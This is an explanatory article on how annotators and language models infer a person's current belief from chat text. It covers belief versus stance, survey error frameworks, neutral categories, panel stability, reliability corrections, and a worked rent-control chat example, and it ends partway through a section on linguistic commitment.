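# Inferring what a person currently believes from conversational text: methods and validity

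## What it means to infer a belief from a conversation

Inferring a belief from a conversation means reading what a person wrote and recording what they think is true. The reader may be a hired annotator, a researcher or a language model, and what they record is called a belief label. The practice grew out of coding free-text survey answers and automatically detecting opinions on social media.

An invented chat shows why it is hard to infer a belief from a conversation. A user asks an AI assistant, "Isn't it true that rent control just makes housing scarcer?" The assistant answers, and the user then requests a one-page case for rent control, for a class. The assistant writes it, and the user replies, "OK, that makes sense, thanks."

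Suppose three careful readers must say whether this user believes that rent control reduces the supply of housing. The first says yes, because people seldom begin with "isn't it true that" unless they lean towards the claim, and the user never takes it back. The second says no, because the user has since read and accepted a page of argument for rent control, and so has probably dropped the view in the opening question. The third says it is impossible to tell from the chat, because the opening question may repeat something a teacher said, students often write for a side they did not choose, and "that makes sense" is an ordinary way to end an exchange. The readers disagree only about what the user was doing with the words. They cannot settle this from the transcript, though the user probably could if asked.

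Researchers who track public opinion want such labels because surveys are expensive and fewer people now agree to take part. Online text promises larger samples at lower cost (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019, *TED-On*), and it captures reactions to sudden events that a survey can ask about only afterwards. AI developers want the labels to test whether a model flatters, persuades or misleads its users. Each test needs some account of what the user believed to begin with. If the developer mislabels the rent-control user's belief, a test for flattery compares the model's reply with a view the user didn't hold.

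### Belief, attitude, expressed stance and self-report

A belief is what a person takes to be true, with some degree of confidence, whether or not they ever say it. It need not be a considered view. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include believing that one has a head and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Psychologists put more weight on the degree of confidence. In *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion*, Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2021) define a belief as a subjective probability that something has some attribute or stands in some relation to something else. On that definition, the rent-control user might be 80% or 55% sure that the policy shrinks supply, and we couldn't tell which from a plain "yes".

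An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a policy or a politician. (Philosophers use the word differently when they call belief a "propositional attitude".) In a standard psychological definition, Eagly and Chaiken distinguish the inner tendency to evaluate from the responses that express it.

Beliefs about a policy are distinct from attitudes towards it. Someone can believe that rent control makes housing scarcer and still support it because it keeps poorer tenants in their homes. In a survey experiment with 18,000 respondents in Germany, Dolls, Schüle and Windsteiger (2025) found that support for rent control fell among people who read about its unwelcome effects on prices and supply, and rose among those who read that it can keep poorer tenants from being pushed out. Because several beliefs affect support, and in opposite directions, we can't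 infer what someone believes about supply from their support for the policy. Müller and Gsottbauer (2022), in *Why Do People Demand Rent Control?*, measured beliefs about the policy and preferences for it separately. The reader who answered "no" above treated them as the same thing. Even a sincere "that makes sense" might signal approval of the policy without any change in the belief about scarcity.

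Expressed stance is the position that a text conveys for or against a target. The one-page case for rent control clearly expresses a stance in favor, and would do so whoever had requested it. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, distinguish stance from attitude because stance is generally public and attitude private, so the two are related but can differ. They also found 28 distinct usages of "stance" across 19 studies. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, a survey by Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), describes stance detection in one place as determining a user's opinion and in another as determining the position a text expresses. These two tasks have different answers for the student with an assignment.

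A self-report is a person's own answer when asked what they believe. It is the obvious check on a label, but it is also imperfect. Sen and colleagues call it response error when a respondent understands the question but cannot answer truthfully, usually because memory fails, or does not want to, often for the sake of appearances. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example from dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, even though others could measure it. Answers about beliefs also change when the question is repeated, for reasons that have little to do with honesty.

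### Why nobody observes a belief directly

Social scientists call a quantity latent when they cannot observe it and must infer it from things they can observe. Belief is latent, and one philosophical account of it shows why the inference is hard. On the traditional dispositional view, to believe a claim is to be disposed to act in certain ways, such as assenting to it. But the person can be expected to assent only if they understand the language and want to reveal their true opinion. Critics point out that people with the same belief behave differently when they want different things. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they would rather stay dry. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to stay silent.

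Other philosophers hold that a belief is a representation stored in the mind, and that behaviour is only evidence of it. The dispute makes little difference to someone reading chat logs, because on either account a message depends on both the writer's belief and the writer's purposes, and the reader sees only the message.

A little algebra shows what follows for labelling. Jacobs and Wallach write a single measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error, ĥₙ = h + εₙ. If the ruler has no bias, the errors cancel over many measurements and the average approaches h. Now let several readers estimate how confident the rent-control user is that the policy shrinks supply. Each estimate is better written as

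Lₙ = b + d + eₙ

where b is the user's real confidence, eₙ is the slip peculiar to reader n, and d is whatever pushes all the readers the same way, for instance a leading question that the user had copied from a worksheet. Adding readers shrinks the average of the eₙ towards zero. The average label then approaches b + d, and a thousand readers leave d exactly as large as three do.

### The chain from belief to label

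Turning a user's belief into a number in a dataset takes several steps, and each can go wrong separately. Sen and colleagues named these errors by adapting the error framework of survey methodology to online "traces", their word for the posts, searches and clicks that people leave on a platform. They wrote mainly about social media and the web, but their scheme can be applied fairly easily to chat logs.

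| Link | In the rent-control chat | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| From a general idea to a defined belief | "The user's view of rent control" could mean its effect on supply, its effect on rents, or approval of the policy | Mismatch between the concept and its measurement |
| From the belief to the message | The user is writing to get coursework done | Response error (in surveys); platform affordances error (online) |
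| From all the messages to the text the reader sees | A keyword search for "rent control" misses "OK, that makes sense, thanks" | Trace selection error |
| From the text to the label | The reader takes the assigned essay for the user's own view | Trace augmentation error |
| From several labels to one estimate | A "yes" and a "no" average out to "neutral" | Trace measurement error |

Conversation differs most from a survey in how a belief becomes a message. A survey researcher asks everyone the same question. A classic American one is whether the respondent approves or disapproves of the way the president is handling the job. An analyst working from tweets has to decide whether a kind word about the president counts as approval, since it may be about the president's private life. A platform's design and customs, known as "platform affordances", also shape what people write. An assistant built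 to carry out requests will collect a lot of text that users wanted for purposes other than stating an opinion.

Readers can disagree at more than one step of the inference. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate AI systems should separate the debate about whether a concept is defined correctly from the debate about whether an instrument measures the concept as defined. If one reader is labelling a belief about supply and another is labelling approval of the policy, a written definition will get them labelling the same thing. If both are labelling the belief about supply and still disagree about the leading question, the problem is in how they read the text rather than in the definition. Wallach and colleagues add that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally accepted labels to check against, so evidence that a measure works has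 to come from several partial sources.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of variation in a measure that is not random error. If σ²ₓ is the variance of the labels across users and σ²ₑ is the part of it due to random error, reliability is 1 − σ²ₑ/σ²ₓ. Validity is how well a measure captures what its makers say it captures. Jacobs and Wallach borrow the questions "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" to summarize reliability and validity. Random error (eₙ in the algebra above) reduces reliability, and systematic error (d) reduces validity, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of the use of language models as judges, explains.

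Unreliable measures tend to be easy to notice because their results are inconsistent. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model of teacher effectiveness that scored Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A measure that is consistent but wrong is harder to detect. They give the example of software that some American hospital programmes use to select the patients with the greatest medical needs for extra help. The software predicts each patient's future cost of care and uses that as the measure of need. Costs are recorded and can be totalled consistently, but Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs because they had different access to care. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

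A belief label could easily have the same defect. Two annotators and a program could all apply the rule "assign the user the position of the last essay they requested" and get the same result every time, but the rule would mislabel any student who had to argue for a position they disagree with.

A language model's readings of a conversation may also be unreliable. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three models, GPT-4o audio and two versions of Gemini, repeatedly score the same call-centre conversations on 213 measures of the user's state. Only 31 measures met their reliability criteria. That proportion may differ for newer models, and for beliefs rather than the emotional and other states measured in these calls. It probably matters more here that some measures too unstable to interpret for a single conversation became stable once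 the researchers pooled the scores. A label can therefore be good enough to describe a population of users but too noisy to establish what a particular user believes now.

### From survey answers to chat logs

Survey researchers faced this problem first, because they had to sort people's answers to open-ended questions into categories. *How to Improve Coding for Open-Ended Survey Data*, a chapter about the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, accepts that coding always loses some information and recommends detailed codebooks so that researchers can at least decide which information to lose. That decision can greatly affect the results. When the ANES asked Americans in 2000 what office William Rehnquist held, its coders marked answers wrong if they placed him on the Supreme Court but didn't call him chief justice. About a tenth of respondents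 were marked correct. When a 2003 survey offered a list of names instead, 63% picked the right one.

In the 2000s, computer scientists began training programs to do a related task, detecting which side a speaker took in congressional debates and, later, in online forums. The best-known version of the task comes from SemEval-2016, a competition in which teams built systems for the same data. To make the dataset, described in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) collected tweets on five targets, including Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion. They removed hashtags that revealed the answer and had at least eight people label each tweet as for the target, against it, or neither. Nineteen teams entered. The best system reached an F-score, a combined measure of correct and missed labels, of 67.8 out of 100, and the organizers' own simpler system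 later reached 70.3.

Several of their decisions still shape the field. Mohammad and colleagues told annotators to choose "supports" even when they could not infer the author's own position, as long as the tweet echoed somebody else's favourable view, as a retweet or a quotation might. A label of "favor" in these data therefore does not always mean that the author was in favour. They also warned that a lack of evidence for either side does not make an author neutral. But fewer than 1% of the tweets gave positive signs of neutrality, so they merged those with the tweets that gave no clue, and a single category now covers both "undecided" and "cannot tell". On average, 73.1% of a tweet's annotators chose the majority label. The organizers set aside the tweets on which fewer than 60% agreed, about 28% of the total. This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but it removes difficult cases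 such as the rent-control chat, which three readers labelled in three different ways.

For years researchers judged stance detectors almost entirely by how well they matched annotators' labels. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) instead compared annotators' labels for 1,129 Twitter users with the users' own survey answers. They traced the mismatches to the time between tweet and survey, errors by both respondents and annotators, and a difference in what the two methods measure. Stance detection measures the attitudes annotators perceive in what people express, while a poll measures the attitudes people perceive in themselves when a researcher asks.

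Language models then removed much of the labour. Earlier systems needed labelled examples for each new target, whereas a large language model can label stance from an instruction alone. Pangtey and colleagues chart a steep rise in studies using language models between 2019 and early 2025. This convenience has also helped spread the practice to conversations with machines, where Krzemińska and colleagues observe that inference increasingly replaces asking the user. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), a language-model judge labels whether users and assistants attribute mental states to themselves or to each other in each message, and it matched the human coders' consensus on 95% of labels. The conversations are simulated, so there was no person to ask, but this hardly matters for that task because the labels concern what a message states, as in "I'm feeling optimistic!", and trained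 coders are a fair standard for that. But a consensus of coders on what the rent-control user believes would only be another interpretation of the same three messages.

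## Choosing the belief, the scale and the moment

The three readers of the rent-control chat had to say whether the user believes that rent control reduces the supply of housing. That question doesn't specify which kind of rent control is meant, how sure the user must be to count as a "yes", or whether the answer should describe the user before or after the assistant's essay, so a written definition has to specify all three.

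### What the label is about

A label can concern one proposition or a whole topic. More messages bear on a topic such as "lockdowns", but it is too broad a target because people can give the same answer about it for unrelated reasons. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, encountered this problem when he asked a political elite whether federal aid to public schools, if Congress voted for it, should go to segregated schools. Some said no because they opposed federal aid to any school, whatever they thought of segregation. Converse set aside the 7% who showed signs of answering a different question, which an analyst who had only the word "no" could not have done.

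A narrowly worded statement can still reflect a broader attitude. In Converse's sample of ordinary Americans, answers about school desegregation and about fair treatment of Black people in jobs and housing correlated at 0.57, well above any other pair of issues. He took this as a sign that many people answered both questions from their general feeling towards Black people. A user's remarks about rent control and housing supply might similarly express a feeling about landlords.

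The next choice is what to measure about the proposition. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) notes that agree/disagree scales have been extremely popular for a century. But "strongly agree" is ambiguous when the target is a belief. Someone who is certain that rent control shrinks supply slightly and someone who half suspects that it shrinks supply a great deal could both reasonably tick "agree". Construct-specific options instead name the quantity of interest, such as "very likely" to "very unlikely" for confidence, or "many fewer homes" to "many more homes" for the size of the effect.

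The scale should have only as many points as the text can support. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* lists question wording, response options and scale levels among the things that affect error, and notes that there is no gold standard for preferences to show which version is best. When an annotator rates three short chat messages on a 101-point scale, the exact score mostly reflects which numbers that annotator tends to pick. Five bands of confidence are probably as many as an annotator can use, and one who cannot choose a single band can mark several.

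Finally, the label needs a date, because what a question refers to can change while its wording stays the same. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined repeated interviews from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Of all the questions they tested, the one about confidence in the leaders of the executive branch showed the strongest signs of lasting change. When they split the data by period, those signs were substantial only in the panel where a new president had taken office between the first and second interviews, so respondents were judging different people. Similarly, "rent control" can mean one bill before the city council this year and a different bill next year.

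### Four things that get called neutral

Where Mohammad and colleagues' tweet dataset has one catch-all category, a belief label needs at least four. Suppose the target is the effect of rent control on supply:

- "From what I've read, it hardly changes the number of homes" states a **middle position**. On a scale from "many fewer homes" to "many more", it belongs at the centre, and the user may hold it with complete confidence.
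- "Landlords sell up, but then new buildings are usually exempt, so I go back and forth" expresses **ambivalence**. The user has reasons on both sides and hasn't settled between them.
- "No idea, I've never thought about it" reports **no opinion**.
- "Write a one-page case for rent control for my class" gives **no evidence** of what the user thinks.

The first three describe the person, while the fourth describes only the transcript. An analyst who scores all four as zero counts people who said nothing relevant as moderates. Suppose that, of 100 users, 30 say that rent control shrinks supply, 10 say that it doesn't, and 60 say nothing relevant. With scores of +1, −1 and 0, the average is 0.2, which suggests a population near the middle. Among the 40 users who stated a view, the average is 0.5. Neither average need be right for all 100, since people who volunteer a view may differ from those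 who don't, but the second at least leaves out the 60 users whose views are unknown.

In survey data, people are less likely to repeat a middle answer than to repeat that they have no opinion. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, compared the answers the same Americans gave in January and June 1980 on whether their country should try to get along with Russia. Only about a fifth of those who chose the middle of the scale in January chose it again in June, and most of the rest had moved to one side or the other. Of those who were unsure or hadn't thought about it, a little over 40% said so again. On a question about government services, about a quarter repeated a middle answer and about a third repeated that they were unsure or hadn't thought about it. A middle answer is therefore weak evidence of a settled moderate view.

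Zaller and Feldman also show how to record ambivalence. In their 1987 pilot study, respondents discussed three policy questions in their own words. Coders used one code for remarks such as "I see merit in both sides" and others for remarks that favoured one side but conceded something to the other. Depending on the issue, 36% to 48% of respondents showed some ambivalence when interviewers asked what had been on their minds as they answered. Roughly 75% did when interviewers made them stop and think about both sides before answering. Most chats contain no such prompt, so a one-sided message does not show that its author sees only one side.

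### A specification for the rent-control chat

With these choices made, the instruction to annotators could look like this.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Person | Whoever typed the user's messages in this chat |
| Proposition | Legal caps on the rents of existing private homes leave fewer homes for rent after ten years than there would otherwise be |
| Quantity | The user's confidence that this is true, whether or not they approve of the policy |
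| Scale | 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%; mark every band that the text leaves plausible |
| Moments | One label for just before the first message, another for just after "OK, that makes sense, thanks" |
| Evidence | All messages in the chat, read in order; nothing about the user's age, location or politics |
| Separate codes | Ambivalent; no opinion; no evidence. A user who thinks the effect is nil goes in 0–20% |
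| Matching question | "How likely do you think it is that…", followed by the proposition, put to the user at the same two moments |

The ten-year horizon and the restriction to existing homes are arbitrary, and a different study might choose others. The user wrote only that rent control "makes housing scarcer", which could also mean that flats become harder to find, so the annotator must judge whether those words bear on the proposition as written. Still, the specification settles part of the readers' disagreement. The second reader argued that the user had probably dropped the view by the end, which concedes that the user may have held it at the start. With separate labels for the start and the end, the two readers can agree about the start and disagree only about the end. And because the labels measure confidence in a claim about supply, approval of the essay does not count as an answer.

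### Whether there is a stable belief to find

All this assumes that the user has a belief about rent control and supply. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how often such assumptions hold.

Converse's evidence came from Americans who answered the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 would have done so by chance. People's first answers were also as good a predictor of their third answers as their second answers were. If opinions had been drifting gradually, the second answers should have predicted the third better.

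He explained this with a model he called "black and white", in which some people hold a firm opinion and always repeat it, and the rest answer as if tossing a coin. The coin-tossers agree with themselves half the time, so if a share *p* of the public is firm, the share giving the same answer twice is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. Setting that equal to 13/20 gives *p* = 0.3. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about government and private business in housing and electric power, though less well for the others. It also implies that repeated answers can mislead anyone judging individuals, because on an evenly balanced question a quarter of the coin-tossers will give the same answer three times running, just as people with firm opinions do.

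If Converse was right, most people have no real belief about an abstract issue for a label to describe. But he thought each issue had its own public, made up of the people who cared about it. People who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it. A user who raises rent control without being asked may be one of these people, unless the topic was assigned, for example by a teacher.

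Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated the error caused by vague questions and concluded that it explained nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's case. A person with a fixed attitude may answer "agree" to a vague question one year and "disagree" the next. Achen looked for the kinds of people whose answers were especially noisy and found only slight differences, which is hard to reconcile with a public divided into people with firm attitudes and people who answer at random. He also pointed out that Converse had revised the questions before putting them to congressmen, because the simple wording made them hard to answer.

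Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder took up the measurement-error argument in 2008 by averaging many survey questions on the same broad subject, so that errors on separate questions partly cancelled. If one question has reliability ρ, the average of *k* comparable questions with independent errors has reliability *k*ρ/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), so ten questions with a reliability of only 0.40 give an average with a reliability of 0.87. They found that opinions measured this way were stable across much of the public. But averaging removes whatever is specific to each question along with the noise, so the stability they found is in views on broad subjects. Ten questions on housing policy could reliably show that someone favours government intervention without showing what they think rent caps do to supply.

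Zaller and Feldman argued that most people hold a mixture of "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side or the other, rather than the single attitude that Converse and Achen both assumed was normal. In their account, people answer a question by averaging whichever considerations are at the top of their minds, and recent events or earlier questions affect which those are. One teacher in their pilot study emphatically wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Neither answer was careless or insincere. In a Cold War experiment they cite, 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% would if an interviewer had first asked about American reporters in Russia.

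In their theory, the surrounding conversation partly determines the answer. The rent-control user began with scarcity and then read a page of arguments for the policy. If asked at that point, the user would probably draw on that page, and might answer differently a week later without a lasting change of mind.

Kiley and Vaisey tested how often change does last. In one of their models people update, so each answer starts from the previous one and older answers add nothing. In the other, people have a settled position and depart from it only temporarily, so two earlier answers are equally informative. To compare the models they predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

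expected third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β measures how predictable people are, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 means people return to a settled position, and a φ near 1 means changes last. Across 183 questions and scales, most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% of them showed no evidence of updating.

Their worked example is a question about legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews, and 147 of those kept the new answer at the third. If every change had been temporary or an error, about 129 would have kept it. The 18 extra people are less than 1% of the sample, and the share who changed lastingly was about that small for most questions. Attitudes to gay rights changed more durably, at a time when political leaders were publicly revising theirs.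 On some questions, including where people placed themselves between liberal and conservative, only respondents aged 30 or under showed any updating.

Other panel studies broadly agree. Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020) found that immigration attitudes in nine panels were remarkably stable after accounting for measurement error. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which used six longer-running panels, found that adults do change lastingly, but only a little compared with how much they differ from one another.

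None of this explains why people answer the same question so inconsistently. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question, usually a choice between hypothetical candidates, twice in one survey with a few similar questions in between. On average across 53 surveys, 23% changed their answer within minutes. Improving the wording of four questions from the American National Election Studies didn't significantly reduce instability for any of them. Showing the same prompt before the question both times didn't reduce it either, which is some evidence against the idea that people change their answers because different considerations come to mind.

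They argue instead that choice is partly random even when people know what they think. In one experiment they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote in each of four offices. Anyone choosing consistently should pick A every time, but 45% did not. Some may have been hedging across the offices, and people probably care less about choices between invented candidates than about their own convictions. If the account is right, though, it is a reason to label confidence rather than "yes" or "no". Someone who is 75% sure, and says "yes" 75% of the time, will contradict themselves 37.5% of the time when asked twice (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), even though their confidence hasn't changed.

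The panel evidence is inconsistent with Converse's view as a general account, at least for familiar political subjects, where most people seem to have a leaning that they return to. It is weaker evidence against his view when applied to technical claims. Few people have a ready estimate of how many homes a rent cap removes from the market, so annotators using the specification above will probably need to use "no opinion" and "no evidence" often.

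### Separating noise from change with three interviews

If the same people answer a question twice and their answers correlate at only 0.60, either the measure is noisy or people have changed. Two interviews aren't enough to tell which, but in 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that three are, under certain assumptions.

Let ρ be the reliability of the question, the same at every interview. Since ρ is the share of variation in the answers that comes from the true attitude, a single answer correlates with the true attitude at √ρ. Let s₁₂ be the correlation between people's true attitudes at the first and second interviews, and s₂₃ the same for the second and third. The correlations between the answers are then

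r₁₂ = √ρ × s₁₂ × √ρ = ρs₁₂

r₂₃ = ρs₂₃

r₁₃ = ρs₁₂s₂₃

The third line assumes that the first attitude is related to the third only by way of the second. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third leaves the reliability, and dividing the third by the second leaves the stability of the true attitude:

ρ = r₁₂r₂₃/r₁₃ and s₁₂ = r₁₃/r₂₃

If r₁₂ = r₂₃ = 0.60 and r₁₃ = 0.50, reliability is 0.60 × 0.60/0.50 = 0.72 and stability is 0.50/0.60 = 0.83. True attitudes therefore correlate at 0.83 from one measurement to the next, but error in measuring them lowers the correlation between successive answers to 0.60.

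The result also limits how strongly any labels can correlate with a survey answer. Even labels that captured every user's true attitude from the chat without error would correlate with one answer at √0.72, or about 0.85. A study that found a correlation of 0.70 would therefore be about 0.15 below the maximum, rather than 0.30.

That limit depends on what counts as error. If a passing thought affects both what a user types and what they answer a minute later, a reader who picks up the thought can exceed 0.85. In Zaller and Feldman's pilot study, coded remarks that people made just after answering a policy question correlated with the answer at about 0.70 on average, although the answers were far from stable. Remarks made just before answering correlated at about 0.40. Zaller and Feldman attributed much of the difference to mistakes in recording the answers in the half of the study where the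 remarks came first.

When Heise's assumptions fail, the effects are predictable. If people remember their last answer and repeat it, r₁₂ and r₂₃ rise more than r₁₃, and the method overstates reliability and understates stability. If people temporarily move away from a settled position and then return to it, as Kiley and Vaisey found, r₁₃ is higher than it would be if each attitude depended only on the one before. The method then understates reliability, overstates stability, and counts real but temporary changes of mind as error. The method also assumes that random errors are unrelated to the attitude itself. Achen noted, about his own similar model, that this can't be quite true at the ends of a scale, because someone who strongly agrees can be misrecorded only as agreeing less. He cut the scales to three points, which should have made the problem worse, and got virtually identical results.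 If r₁₃ exceeds r₂₃, the method gives a stability above 1, which is a sign that an assumption has failed or the sample is too small.

When all three correlations are about equal, as in Converse's pattern, the formulas give a stability of 1 and attribute all the change in answers to noise. But correlations alone cannot show whether that noise comes from some people or from everyone. Every pair of interviews correlates at 0.40 if 40% of people hold firm opinions and 60% answer by coin toss, but also if everybody has a fixed attitude and the question has a reliability of 0.40. In the first population, an annotator could correctly label the 40% with opinions and should decline to label the rest, whereas in the second, every user has an attitude to infer.

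### Correcting for unreliability

Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them, as Revelle and Condon explain in *Reliability*. Researchers often undo this with a standard correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r/√(ρ_label × ρ_answer)

If labels with a reliability of 0.80 correlate at 0.55 with self-reports that have a reliability of 0.72, the corrected correlation is 0.55/√(0.80 × 0.72), or about 0.72. This estimates how strongly the two would correlate if neither contained random error.

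Anyone who uses the study's labels also gets their noise, which the corrected figure removes. It is more honest to correct only for noise in the self-reports, which gives 0.55/√0.72 = 0.65, and to print the uncorrected 0.55 beside it.

The correction also depends on accurate estimates of reliability. If an analyst estimates the reliability of the self-reports from a retest two years later, real changes of mind count as noise, so the reliability comes out too low and the corrected correlation too high. With an observed correlation of 0.75 and reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.90, the corrected correlation is 1.12, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The correction increases the uncertainty by the same factor as the correlation, so a corrected result from a small sample can be very imprecise.

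The correction accounts only for random error, so it doesn't remove mistakes that all the annotators share. If users' survey answers are biased in the same direction as those mistakes for an unrelated reason, such as politeness, the shared bias raises the observed correlation and the correction raises it further. Change scores add another problem because each is the difference between two labels and contains the noise of both.

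### How quickly a statement goes out of date

Many chat assistants keep notes about a user between conversations. Suppose one of them stored "believes rent control reduces supply" last March. Whether that note is still evidence of what the user believes depends on how fast such beliefs change and how good the evidence was in March.

In Heise's model, as *Stability coefficients in longitudinal studies* (1993) shows, the correlation between two answers falls exponentially with the time between them if reliability stays constant and the process of change is steady. After *t* intervals, the correlation is ρs^t. The correlation between an old answer and today's true attitude is √ρ × s^t. With the figures above, an answer given today correlates with today's attitude at 0.85, one from one interval ago at 0.71, and one from two intervals ago at 0.59. If an interval is two years, as in the General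 Social Survey panels, the decline is slow.

Statements age even more slowly on most of the questions that Kiley and Vaisey examined. People's answers from two years ago predicted their present answers no better than their answers from four years ago. The weight φ on the more recent answer is 0.68 in the worked example, and it was below 0.6 for most of their questions. On such subjects, a statement's age hardly affects its reliability, and most of a single statement's unreliability was already present on the day the person made it.

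An assistant should therefore combine a person's old and new statements rather than replace the old with the new. If people have a settled position and a single statement has a reliability of 0.60, one statement correlates with that position at 0.77 and the average of two at 0.87. Even in the worked example, where attitudes do drift, the best prediction gives the older answer nearly half the weight of the newer one. Statements can't be combined this way if the assistant stores only a conclusion such as "opposes rent control", so it would need to keep the user's words, their date and the proposition they concerned.

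Some events do justify discarding an old statement. The user may say that they have changed their mind, or the policy itself may have changed, just as the survey question about the executive branch came to refer to a different president. Recent statements should also count for more when the user is younger or when public leaders are revising their positions on the subject. The panels provide little evidence about changes over days or weeks, or about the practical beliefs that fill many chats, such as whether a shop is open, which can change as soon as the user checks.

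"Currently" can also mean either at this moment or over the longer term. A developer testing whether an assistant's last reply misled someone needs to know what the person believes right after reading it, including the effect of whatever it just brought to mind. An assistant deciding what to remember for next month needs to know the position the user will return to. After writing "OK, that makes sense, thanks", the rent-control user might be 40% confident at that moment but return to 70%, and a study that asked them a week later would check only the longer-term belief.

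## What a person's words do and do not show about their beliefs

A message is evidence of a belief to the extent that people who hold the belief are more likely to write it than people who don't. Suppose, for illustration, that an annotator starts at even odds on whether the rent-control user thinks the policy shrinks supply, and judges that believers would ask "Isn't it true that rent control just makes housing scarcer?" four times as often as non-believers. The odds are then four to one, a probability of 80%. If the user also requests a one-page case for rent control for a class, and believers and non-believers are equally likely to do so, the odds stay at four to one, however passionate the essay is. Annotators seldom put numbers on such judgements, but they still have to make them, and how much a message shows depends heavily on the kind of utterance.

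### What each kind of utterance supports

| Utterance | Example | What an annotator can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | "Rent control cuts supply." | The user probably believes it, with unknown confidence |
| Hedged assertion | "I think it probably cuts supply a bit." | The user leans towards it, perhaps strongly |
| Presupposition | "Why does rent control cut supply?" | The user takes it for granted, unless the question is borrowed |
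| Question | "Does rent control cut supply?" | The user may be unsure; a leading question suggests a lean |
| Reported speech | "My landlord says it cuts supply." | The landlord's view, not the user's |
| Hypothetical | "Suppose it cuts supply. What happens to wages?" | Nothing about whether the user believes it |
| Joke | "Sure, and rent control causes bad weather too." | Often the reverse of the literal meaning |
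| Role-play | "I'm the landlord, you're the mayor. Your cap will ruin me!" | The character's view |
| Pasted text | A newspaper column with no comment | An interest in the column |
| Writing task for someone else | "Write my boss's speech against the cap." | Nothing about the user's own view |
| Polite assent | "OK, that makes sense, thanks." | The user has followed the reply and may accept it |

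A hedge such as "I think" can signal doubt, but people also use it to sound less blunt about views they are sure of. An annotator who sees a hedge should therefore mark a wider range of confidence, not just a lower one.

Presuppositions are easy to miss because the sentence is about something else. Hofmann, de Marneffe and Tonhauser (2023) give two examples in *Projection variability of clausal complements across different operators*. Someone who asks "Does Cole know that Julian dances salsa?" assumes that Julian does, while someone who asks whether Cole *thinks* so takes no position. A user who asks why rent control cuts supply similarly treats the effect as settled, which is quite strong evidence that they believe it. But exam questions take the same form, and the user may be a student who typed one in.

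Utterances can also be nested. "My professor wants to know why rent control cuts supply" reports a question, and that question presupposes that rent control cuts supply. The annotator should work from the outermost layer inward, which here means attributing the presupposition to the professor. Pasted text is the hardest to attribute because users often leave out quotation marks. A shift from lower-case typing to a polished paragraph may be the only sign that someone else wrote the paragraph.

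Writing tasks also vary in how much they show about the user's views. A user who types "Write to my councillor explaining why I oppose the cap" will presumably sign the letter, so the request is good evidence of the user's attitude to the cap. The letter is weaker evidence that the user believes any particular claim in it, since the assistant chooses the arguments.

### The rent-control chat, turn by turn

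The user opens with a leading question. "Isn't it true that" invites a yes, and "just" makes the policy sound pointless, so the user probably leans towards believing the claim. On the five-band scale in the specification above, an annotator could reasonably mark every band from 40% upwards for the user's belief before the first message.

If a user neither objects to nor agrees with an assistant's answer, their silence is very weak evidence of what they believe. People drop a subject because they accept the answer, because they disagree but can't be bothered to argue, or because they already have what they came for.

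The request for a one-page case matters mainly because it affects how much the opening question shows about the person's beliefs. Once the annotator knows there is a class, the question seems more likely to have come from a teacher or a reading list. An annotator who labels each message separately would miss this.

"OK, that makes sense, thanks" is polite assent. *Conversational Grounding* (2024) describes how people in a conversation continually check that they share an understanding of what has been exchanged, and much of what they say serves this purpose. "OK" often means only that the person understood the last message. It is also unclear what the user would be accepting here, because the assistant wrote the essay to order and did not offer it as an answer to the opening question. A user who fully approves may be approving of it as usable homework. The same words would be better evidence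 of a change of mind if the assistant had answered the opening question by arguing that rent control does not reduce supply.

For the person's belief just after the last message, the annotator might keep the same three bands and add a 20–40% band. The reader who answered "no" has the weakest case, because it depends on treating thanks for an essay as agreement with it. The reader who answered "yes" can still lean toward "yes" but can't justify a firm label.

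### How linguists annotate commitment

Annotators are partly judging what linguists call a speaker's commitment to a proposition, which is how far the speaker presents it as true. Like expressed stance, commitment can differ from what the speaker privately believes.

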